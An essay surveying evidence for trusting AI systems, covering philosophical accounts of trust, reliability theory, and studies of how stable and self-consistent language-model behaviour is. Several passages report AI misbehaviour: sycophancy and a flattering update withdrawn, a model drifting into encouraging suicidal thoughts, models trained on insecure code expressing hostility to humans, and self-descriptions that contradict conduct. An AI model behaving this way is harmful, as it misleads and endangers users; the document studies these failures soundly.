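# Grounds for trusting AI systems: testing, documentation, reports, press coverage and certification compared

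## What it takes to have good grounds for trust

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the readiness of people to depend on AI systems whose work they do not check in full. An AI system, in the broad sense, is a machine or program that performs tasks which usually call for human intelligence: reading a scan, scoring a loan application, answering questions in ordinary language. Few of the people who depend on such systems built them, and even the builders cannot follow every step that a large system takes. Everyone therefore goes by evidence. It arrives by five routes, and a translator who is thinking of using a chatbot for her work might meet all of them:

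- She can test it, for instance by giving it fifty sentences that she has already translated well and comparing the results.
- She can read what the developer has published about the model's tests and known weaknesses.
- A colleague who has used the chatbot for a year can tell her that it tends to drop footnotes.
- A newspaper may have run a story about a contract that came out of the chatbot with a clause reversed.
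- The company selling the chatbot may show her a certificate, in which an authorised body states that the company meets a named standard.

As a user, the translator decides for herself, with little time and no special access. An auditor examines a system for someone else against a stated standard, and usually sees more of it than a user does. A regulator decides on behalf of the public whether a developer may sell the system and on what terms, and can often compel the developer to hand over documents.

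### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on a system means acting on the expectation that it will perform, whatever the reason for that expectation. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". A driver who relies on a car is disappointed when it fails to start, but someone who trusts a friend with a secret feels betrayed when the friend gives it away, and can fairly ask for an apology. Some philosophers take the extra factor to be goodwill towards the person who trusts, and others take it to be a commitment that the trusted party ought to honour. On a third, less demanding account, trust requires only a rational estimate that the other party will do as expected.

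Several philosophers conclude that trusting an AI system is a category mistake, because software has neither goodwill nor obligations, but people do it anyway. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question of whether people trust AI from the question of whether the philosophers are right. It cites a preprint whose participants found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an odd one.

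As a working definition for both people and software, trust is reliance that accepts some risk without checking each act, because the person relying judges the other worthy of it. This is close to the thin account, which critics say describes only reliance and leaves no room for betrayal. They seem right about the feelings involved, but their objection matters less to the translator, who wants to know whether she has grounds to stop checking every line. The people behind the system can also still betray its customers, since a developer that conceals a failure has wronged them in the ordinary way.

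*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds two conditions. First, the person must be aware of having something to lose. A loan officer trusts a credit-scoring system only if she knows that a wrong score could cost the bank money. Second, the person must trust the system to behave in a particular way, and the paper calls this expected behaviour a contract. It gives the example of two models that each answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. One errs at random, while the other errs in a pattern, and an explanation of the second model reveals which cases it tends to get right. A user can put some trust in the second model on those cases, although its overall score is just as bad. So we can judge whether a system is trustworthy only after specifying what it is trusted to do and on what sort of input.

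Trust is an attitude people hold towards a person or thing, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing. Durán and Pozzi describe the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, although she was not trustworthy. People can also distrust a trustworthy system and avoid using it when it would have served them. Trust does not determine how people act, either. Everett and colleagues mention a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

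Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" when it depends causally on how good the system is, so that making the system worse would lower the trust. Someone who trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional would still trust it if an engineer secretly crippled the underlying model, so that trust is unwarranted even if the tool is good. Researchers can test this by measuring how far people trust a system, degrading or improving it, and measuring again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

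### Why nobody can check every step

Nobody can look inside most modern AI systems and follow how they reach their results, which would be the obvious way to gain good grounds for trusting them. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term for this problem, epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. The paper distinguishes two reasons a person may not know them. She may lack access to the steps because the machine produces and discards them faster than anyone could record them. Or she may have a complete record but be unable to survey it, because checking each entry would take longer than a human working life. A programmer who understands her processor can account for every step of a program that prints one greeting, but according to the paper, the limits of human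 time and attention make this permanently impossible for most scientific computation.

Durán and Pozzi point out that no person or team could halt a deep neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots, partway through a run and give the value of every variable in it. It can be just as hard to trace how a system was made. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. Its AI components may contain the work of hundreds of developers, with little record of how well any of them checked it. A police officer steering that robot towards a suspected bomb laboratory has to decide which information on its screen to believe.

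One response is to write a second program that explains the first. This can be useful. In one case that Durán and Pozzi describe, a report attributed a classifier's odd prediction about a man's income mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, which removed the suspicion that his country of origin had decided it. But the second program may itself be biased or incomplete, and using a third program to check it would raise the same problem again.

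### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek argue that people can have good grounds for trusting a computer's output without knowing the steps that produced it. They build on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and stays in the kitchen, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck. The drinker does not need to know how the pump works. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computers. A person is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

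That leaves the work of showing that a given system is reliable, and they name four sources of evidence.

The first source of trust that Durán and Formanek describe is verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly computes its mathematical model, and validation compares the program's results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result holds when researchers build the model differently. In one example, a team simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy twice, once by tracking individual people and once by tracking flows between populations. The two simulations gave closely matching dates for the epidemic's peak but differed by 5 to 10% in the number of people it would reach, so the date had firmer support than the size. The third source is the track record of the techniques used, including their failures.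 The fourth is expert knowledge, which shapes the model's assumptions and the range of results considered plausible. Durán and Formanek call it rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they accept that climate scientists have to rely on it where validation data are scarce.

Goldman's original theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this, though indirectly. They hold that a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for thinking the procedure is sound. A simulation that draws its starting positions from a faulty random-number generator will mislead its users, however carefully they check the rest. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

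Their paper was about simulations of the kind physicists and epidemiologists run. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, especially machine learning, and regroups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator": the algorithm's technical performance, its fit with established scientific knowledge and practice, and its acceptance by communities that have tested and debated it. A notorious experiment illustrates why performance is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the first result was not due to overfitting. The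 network did well by the usual technical standards, but criminality depends on laws, courts and circumstances, and Durán argues that no score could justify believing that a man is a criminal from the curve of his mouth.

He adds that an AI system's reliability may vary from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a reputation for success in the United States, though this was partly exaggerated, according to later reports. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local clinicians judged best.

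The theory has weaknesses. A system that is nearly always right can still tell a cancer patient that she is healthy, and knowing that it is "reliable most of the time" doesn't help her doctor decide whether to keep using it. Durán and Pozzi also worry that an assessor usually has only a few of the relevant indicators and gives those few too much weight. Schmidt and Blatt argue that what matters is the reliability of the person and the machine together. An officer who reads "door, 100%" on the robot's display as certainty will form worse beliefs than a developer who knows how loose the system's figures are. They also argue that the required reliability should rise with the stakes, so an error rate that is tolerable in one use disqualifies the same system in another.

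The espresso example also depends on the machine staying the same, but the behaviour of AI systems can change with wording, context and updates.

### Judging by the working or by the conduct

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two causes of warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic, and explain both with doctors. Intrinsic trust rests on how the doctor reasons, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies for her advice. Extrinsic trust rests on conduct, as when the patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. To have intrinsic trust in an AI system, a user must understand how the system really reaches its answers and already have a view of what good reasoning in that field looks like. A layperson facing an expert task lacks that view, however simple the model is.

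Most people have to rely on extrinsic trust, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as essentially trust in the evaluation. It can come from an expert's opinion, the system's record in actual use, or test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers. This trust has the same weaknesses as the evaluation behind it. A test set supports trust only if its cases resemble the ones the user will bring and its scoring captures what the user cares about. Scoring can be hard, as Jacovi and colleagues show with the example of fairness, which has several formal measures that no solution satisfies all at once.

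Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a system at will and observe what it does is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while insight into its workings is neither. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines they could not explain. But the argument depends on the premise that a model is a fixed function, which always returns the same output for the same input. An electrocardiogram machine comes fairly close to this, but a chatbot's provider can alter it overnight, so it takes further argument to apply yesterday's observations today. The claim that such observation is necessary also seems too strong for ordinary life, where most users see only a small part of a system's behaviour and rely on someone else's word for the rest.

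### Taking someone's word

To learn something by testimony is to learn it from someone who tells you. Four of the five routes rely on testimony, and the exception is tests that a person runs herself. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that no one can master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony and expertise of others.

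Philosophers have long disagreed about when a person may accept what someone tells her. In one tradition, which goes back to David Hume, she needs her own reasons to think the speaker is reliable. In another, which goes back to Thomas Reid, she may accept the claim unless there is a reason to doubt it. The second view is easier to accept when a stranger is giving directions. But when a company describes its own product, its interest in selling the product is a reason for doubt, so the hearer needs much the same grounds for trust under either view.

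A listener has to judge whether a speaker is competent, meaning in a position to know, and sincere, meaning that she says what she believes. Psychological research that Everett and colleagues review suggests that people look for both when they assess each other. Sources of evidence about AI tend to be strong in one and doubtful in the other. A developer's engineers know the model better than anyone, but their employer profits from praise of it. A user who posts an enthusiastic review usually has nothing to gain but may not have noticed that a third of the answers were wrong. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other. Laypeople also struggle to tell which experts to believe, which is why Schmidt and Blatt argue for institutions that certify.

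Jacovi and colleagues note that when a non-expert accepts an expert's verdict on a system, her trust in the expert is trust between people. Relying on testimony therefore involves a richer kind of trust than software can support.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence that a system is sound can be weak. The likelihood ratio measures its strength by dividing the probability of the evidence if the system is sound by its probability if the system is not. A person multiplies the odds she gave before seeing the evidence by this ratio to get her updated odds.

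Suppose someone thinks a system is as likely to be sound as unsound, which is odds of 1 to 1, and then reads a favourable review. Suppose 90% of sound systems get such a review, and so do 60% of unsound ones, because reviewers are generous and faults take time to surface. A favourable review is then 1.5 times as likely for a sound system as for an unsound one (0.9 divided by 0.6). The odds become 1.5 to 1, and the reader's confidence that the system is sound rises from 50% to 60%. Counting systems gives the same answer. Of 100 sound and 100 unsound systems, 150 get favourable reviews, and 90 of those 150, or 60%, are sound.

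| What she reads | If sound | If unsound | Ratio | Confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable review, generous reviewers | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Unfavourable review, same reviewers | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Favourable review, strict reviewers | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

Generous and strict reviewers praise sound systems equally often, but praise from strict reviewers is much stronger evidence because they seldom praise bad systems. In practice nobody has exact figures like these, but a rough guess at the "if unsound" column is often enough to show that impressive evidence should raise her trust very little.

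The likelihood ratio and the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues usually agree, but a polished interface is an exception. Well-funded developers tend to produce both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a polished interface is slightly more probable if the system is sound, which puts its ratio a little above 1. Trust based on the interface would still be unwarranted by their test, because it would persist however badly the model was damaged. Such evidence can help a person compare unfamiliar products, but it can't help them notice that a familiar one has got worse.

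### Four questions for every route

A hospital is considering a chatbot to advise patients, and the vendor says the chatbot passed a medical licensing exam. Four questions apply to the vendor's claim and to evidence from any of the five routes.

1. What claim does it support? The result bears on answering examination questions, which set out the relevant facts in order. The hospital needs to know about advising frightened people who leave half the facts out.
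2. Who produced it, and with what interest? The vendor chose the examination, ran it and stands to make the sale. It may be reporting honestly, but the hospital has reason to ask whether anyone without a stake has repeated the result.
3. What would it have shown had the system been bad? If chatbots that give poor advice also pass, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same holds if the vendor tried six examinations and mentioned the one that went well.
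4. Which version does it concern? A version is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, together with the settings, instructions and tools it is served with. If the model that sat the examination could search medical databases and the one on offer cannot, the pass belongs to a different version.

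## How stable the behaviour of AI systems is

If someone has a stable character, we can infer much of their unseen behaviour from a few acts we have seen. For example, a customer leaves her wallet on a shop counter, the shopkeeper runs after her to return it, and from then on she doesn't count her change there. She is assuming that the shopkeeper has a stable character, meaning dispositions that produce the same kind of conduct across situations and over time. Without that assumption, she could conclude only that the shopkeeper acted honestly that afternoon.

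Evidence about AI systems depends on the same step. The translator with her fifty test sentences wants to know about the next five thousand.

### The dispute over human character

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether even people have characters of this kind. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris based the situationist challenge on findings like these. They argued that if such trivial circumstances affect whether someone helps, a broad trait such as kindness explains and predicts much less than we suppose. Doris did allow for narrow traits, so a student might be reliably honest in examinations but still lie to her landlord.

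Some critics doubt the experiments. Others accept that single acts vary a great deal but deny that this refutes the idea of character. *Change is Hard* (2026) recounts the psychologist Seymour Epstein's finding that people's conduct becomes far more consistent across situations when researchers average it over many occasions. William Fleeson later described a trait as a distribution of momentary states. A talkative person is sometimes silent, but over a month she talks more on average than other people. In Fleeson's studies, stable differences between people typically account for 20 to 40% of the variation in behaviour, according to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026). Most of the rest comes from the same person acting differently from one moment to the next.

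### Why averages are easier to predict than single acts

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging helps:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r is the correlation between behaviour in two situations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and k is the number of situations averaged. The result, r_k, is the reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with the average over another k similar situations. If behaviour in two situations correlates at only 0.2, the average over ten situations has a reliability of 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71.

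This happens because the effects of individual situations partly cancel out in the average, while the stable part remains. Suppose 0.2 of the variation is stable and 0.8 comes from the situation. Averaging over ten situations leaves the stable 0.2 unchanged and reduces the rest to 0.08, so the stable part is then 0.2 out of 0.28, which is again 0.71.

| Situations averaged | Reliability if r = 0.2 | Reliability if r = 0.4 |
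|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Single acts remain hard to predict. On the same assumptions, the average of ten observations correlates at only 0.38 with the next single act, and more observations cannot raise the correlation above 0.45. The reply to Harman and Doris therefore works for averages, but their point about individual acts stands. Predictable averages are enough for the translator, who cares about the general quality of a long text, but they are much less useful to a hospital that fears one disastrous answer.

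The formula also assumes that the observed situations are a fair sample of those to come. Fifty sentences from one lease are close to a single situation, and a good average over them is little evidence of how well the system will handle poetry. The formula further assumes that the individual stays the same. A developer can replace a model overnight, whereas people mostly change slowly. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reviews evidence that events such as a change of career are associated with gradual shifts in conscientiousness.

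In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define a trait purely by behaviour, so that they can apply the idea of character to software without claiming that it has an inner life. They compute a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers, from a collection of prompts and responses. A model has the trait consistently to the extent that the score stays close to the same value across new samples, which they measure by the average squared deviation. The definition always refers to a particular range of prompts, so a model may be consistently truthful about geography but erratic about medicine.

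### Three sources of instability

An AI system's behaviour can vary in three ways, and each weakens a different inference from past conduct.

- **Within a version.** The weights, settings and instructions stay fixed, but the output changes with the wording of a question, the order of questions, the role a user assigns or the length of the conversation.
- **Between versions.** The developer updates the model, and observations of the old one may not hold for the new one.
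- **Between model and product.** A company builds a service on the model and adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), a memory of earlier conversations, or tools such as web search.

### Variation within a version

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 25 open large language models, the kind of program that produces text in a chatbot. Using their test framework, PERSIST, they collected over 2 million responses from models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. One questionnaire covers the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other covers Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In both, the model rates its agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

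The team put the questions in 250 random orders and separately wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. The answers varied even with most of the randomness in how a model picks its words switched off. Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of more than 0.3 points per question.

A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. A spread of about that size seems too small to support the suggestion by Tosato and colleagues that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. However, they do have a reason not to be reassured by the steadiness of large models, whose scores lie nearer the ends of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

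Two measures that might have made the answers more consistent often failed to. Letting a model reason in writing before answering generally increased the variation, even in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, commercial models that the team added only for this experiment. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent, while the four larger models in that comparison became more consistent. These results therefore suggest that long conversations are a greater concern with small models, such as those that run on a phone, than with large ones.

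PERSIST measured models' answers to questionnaires and did not observe them performing tasks. Wording can also affect how accurately models perform tasks. Tosato and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which prompts with the same meaning produced accuracy scores up to 76 points apart. That is an extreme case, from models now several generations old.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Stable Personas*, which tested seven models available in late 2025, including GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They instructed each model to play a person with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), worded the instructions in three ways and ran each combination 50 times. In each run, the model wrote an account of a working day and filled in a symptom questionnaire. Three language models then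 rated the account without seeing the instructions. On a sample of 20 accounts, their average ratings closely matched those of five psychologists.

Across 3,473 conversations, the assigned role accounted for 92% of the variation in the questionnaire scores and 90% of the variation in the ratings. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 1%, and differences between identical runs for about 7%.

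These percentages make the models look somewhat more stable than they are, because the roles were so far apart. On a scale from 0 to 36, the average questionnaire score was 1.2 for the low-symptom role and 29 for the high-symptom role, and almost any scatter looks small next to that gap. Within each role, the standard deviation of the score ranged from 1.5 to 4 points, or 4 to 11% of the scale. The 0.3 points in PERSIST are 7.5% of a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison is rough, because the PERSIST figure is for single questions and the other is for a total of twelve, but the two studies seem to differ less in how much variation they found than in whether they describe it as large.

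The team also ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. Between turn 6 and turn 18, the models kept describing their assigned roles in much the same way, and their average questionnaire scores for each role changed by no more than 0.2 points. However, the raters saw the models play the high-symptom role less strongly over the same turns. The raters' scores for that role fell by 3.5 points, with a drop of 5.5 for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

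### The default character and how well it holds

Most chatbot users don't assign the model a role, so they talk to the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters keep to that character. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded its internal activity as it answered 240 questions in each role. The main direction in which this activity differed between roles was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

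Lu and colleagues could then measure where a model sat between these ends during a conversation. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept it near the assistant end. It reliably moved away when users disclosed emotions or asked it to reflect on its own nature. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress and drifted so far that it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by keeping the model's internal activity within its normal range. Across their tests, this method reduced harmful responses without making the models less capable. They conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

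This drift follows a pattern that testers can use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with spreadsheets has more reason to expect it to behave the same way tomorrow than someone who confides in it, so an evaluation meant for people who confide in chatbots has to include conversations of that kind. The experiment does not show whether the largest commercial models drift as easily. Users also cannot apply the remedy themselves, because it requires access to the network's internal activity.

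Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a theory of why a trained character might stay consistent. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on human text. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example serves as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

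The theory explains why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm humans, although nothing in the code mentioned it. On this account, a character who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways too. The wider hostility did not appear when researchers used the same code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for it to be insecure, since someone who does as asked has shown no malice.

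If Marks and colleagues are right, an AI system's good conduct in one area is evidence about its conduct in others, much as it is with people, so a few observed acts can support a broad judgement. But it also follows that a little further training can change conduct far outside the subject it covered. A developer who announces an update to a model's coding ability cannot assume that the update affects only coding.

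Some behaviour fits the theory badly. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a network trying and failing to portray a coherent character. They may be right, but the same explanation could account for any incoherent answer, which makes the theory hard to refute, and the user still received a wrong answer. The three researchers work for a company that sells such an assistant, and they say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

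### What a model's statements about itself are worth

Asking a model to describe itself would take far less work than observing its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' self-descriptions predict how they behave. They gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks borrowed from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, and a word-association task measured stereotyping. They assessed honesty by comparing the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. They assessed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, by counting how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed.

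Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score on the questionnaire but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in to the user.

Half of the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a reasoning model of the kind now common. The larger models did somewhat better. The links went in the same direction as in humans 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen's figure was clearly better than chance.

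The test was also hard, because broad personality scores predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. In a follow-up with 11 models, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore added questions about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, which is about as well as stated intentions predict what people do. The Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing.

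The exceptions were large. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation was negative on average. In the stereotyping task, the correlation across the models as a whole was −0.59, so the more firmly a model stated its intention to judge without bias, the more stereotyped its answers were.

Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the task to a fresh conversation, which is closer to ordinary use. For sycophancy, the link between what the model said and what it did collapsed, apparently because it had depended on the model's earlier statement still being in the text it was continuing. Sycophantic behaviour did not carry over from one conversation to another, whereas stereotyping was almost identical each time and honesty was partly consistent. Questioning a model about a disposition cannot measure it unless the disposition is stable.

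*Stable Personas* also reports that models with no role to play rated themselves at an average of 14.7 out of 36 for ADHD symptoms on questionnaires, while raters scored their writing at 2.2. This is probably because models describe themselves in phrases learned from people. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending machine, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

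A chatbot's assurance that it will tell users when they are wrong is weak evidence that it will do so, because a sycophantic model is about as likely to give that assurance as a candid one. A user would learn more by making a false claim in several separate conversations and seeing whether the chatbot corrects it.

### Change between versions

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how a model's manner changes between releases. They gave 500 prompts to successive versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini released over about a year, and paired each response with one from GPT-4o. Another model judged which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as confidence or flattery. A trait's score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the version under test, minus the share in which it chose GPT-4o. It runs from −1 to 1, and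 0 means no difference.

Some traits hardly changed, such as how much a model raises ethical considerations. The use of bold and italic type varied widely, even among models from the same developer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini became more alike in how often they complimented the user, and ChatGPT's manner changed the most over the period.

Two versions of a model can differ greatly despite having similar names. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick to the public, but the version on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, was an experimental one. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. Their judge found the experimental version more verbose in almost every pair of responses (a score of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95). A developer who chose the public model because of the ranking would have relied on votes for a different version.

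Most of these traits concern style, which can change without affecting accuracy or safety. For instance, the two Maverick versions barely differed in how readily they acknowledged their own limits. Still, developers do not always intend or foresee the changes that reach users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. In 2026, it traced its models' habit of bringing up goblins to flawed personality training.

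### Change between model and product

A bank's chatbot and a children's tutor may run on the same model and behave quite differently. In *Stable Personas*, the role given in the instructions affected raters' scores far more than the choice among seven models from competing developers, which accounted for only 2.6% of the variation. The gap between the two effects would be smaller with less extreme roles. But a customer who knows only which company's model a service uses knows little about how that service will present itself.

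Instructions change how a model sounds, but it is less clear that they change what it does. *Stable Personas* tested only how models described themselves in their role. When models had to make choices in *The Personality Illusion*, neither their risk-taking nor their sycophancy reliably followed the role. An operator who writes "be cautious" in a system prompt may therefore get a cautious tone but the same decisions as before. She also can't assume that an instruction that worked in one setting will work in another. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a study in which the same personality prompt had different effects in four conversational settings.

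Memory and tools give a chatbot text that the original tester never saw. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has a different history with each customer, and PERSIST showed that history alone can make a model's behaviour more or less stable. A chatbot that searches the web reads whatever is on the pages it finds. Two people using the same product on the same day may therefore have good reason to judge it differently.

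### What has to stay the same for each route

A user who tests a system herself needs it to behave the same way in real work as it did in the trial. Differences between the model and the product mostly don't affect her results, because she tests the product she will use, with its system prompt and tools in place. Her results may still not hold in situations she didn't try or after the next update.

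Developers' documents usually describe a model as it was at release, under the developer's own settings. They help a customer of another company's service only if the behaviour they describe stays the same under that company's instructions and tools. A refusal that training has made firm may well persist, but a friendly tone probably won't.

Other people's reports are a reliable guide to an AI system only if it behaves consistently across users and over time. A colleague brings different questions and a different history, so the system may respond differently to her. If she has used a chatbot for a year, her impression may also combine several versions and not exactly match any of them.

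A newspaper story typically reports one striking act, the kind of event that is hardest to predict from average behaviour. It becomes evidence of how the system tends to behave if others can reproduce the act, or if the story identifies the circumstances that triggered it. It is weaker evidence about the current system once the developer has changed the model in response.

Certificates depend most on stable behaviour, because they stay in force for a stated period, often years, and a model may change many times before they expire. A certificate for a model's behaviour is sound only for the version tested, unless someone repeats the tests after each update. A certificate for how a company manages its models can outlast any one version if the company keeps following the same practices, but it is only indirect evidence of what the chatbot will do.

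## Trying the system yourself

The translator who tests the chatbot on fifty sentences chooses the sentences, judges the translations, infers how the chatbot will do on sentences she has not tried, and decides which work to give it. The inference is easy to overlook because she does not write it down. For example, if the chatbot translates a difficult liability clause correctly, she will probably assume that it can translate a letter about parking.

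### From a few answers to all the rest

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalization function. It takes one question and the model's response, and gives the person's estimate of the probability that the model will answer another question correctly. The person then uses the model wherever that estimate is high enough.

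The more harm a mistake would do, the higher the estimated chance of a right answer has to be. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, giving the system a question is worthwhile only when that estimate exceeds α / (1 + α). The threshold is 50% when the harm and the good are equal, and 99% when the harm is 99 times as large.

An invented example in the paper shows how a more capable model can serve people worse. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The arithmetic model can do nothing else, while the calculus model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the arithmetic model finds its limits and gives it only arithmetic. But a user who sees the calculus model succeed at multivariable calculus concludes that it can do mathematics and gives it all kinds of problems,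 including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The arithmetic model receives 100 and gets them all right. The calculus model can answer everything the arithmetic model can, but it receives 300 and gets 100 wrong. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts α points, the arithmetic model scores 100 and the calculus model scores 200 − 100α. The scores are equal when α is 1. When α is 10, the calculus model's user ends up with −800 points.

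Vafa and colleagues surveyed paid participants online to find out how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs did not change participants' estimates, so the researchers focused on pairs that an algorithm predicted would change them. They gathered 18,972 examples in all.

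They used these examples to train BERT, a small language model, to predict when a belief would change. It did fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which suggests that people generalise in regular ways. According to its predictions, a right answer about a television sitcom does not affect what people expect of a model's arithmetic. Wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones, with an average probability of 46% compared with 32%.

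Finally, Vafa and colleagues compared people's beliefs, as predicted by BERT, with how eight models actually performed. Their score is higher when people expect a model to succeed on the questions it gets right and fail on those it gets wrong. Wrong answers count more as the threshold rises.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
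| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold but last at 99%, behind much weaker models, because people would expect too much of it after seeing it succeed. The reversal is slight, however, as GPT-4 still led at 90% and trailed Alpaca by only 0.013 at 99%. The study also used BERT to estimate each belief from a single answer, whereas a real user sees many. The result shows that a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it when mistakes have serious consequences, but not how often this happens.

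All eight models date from before 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models, which would answer far more of these questions correctly. The way people generalise may have changed less than the models have.

### Expecting an AI to fail where people fail

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predict one another's choices much better than they predict an AI's. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people also expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, and they continue to expect this after seeing evidence against it.

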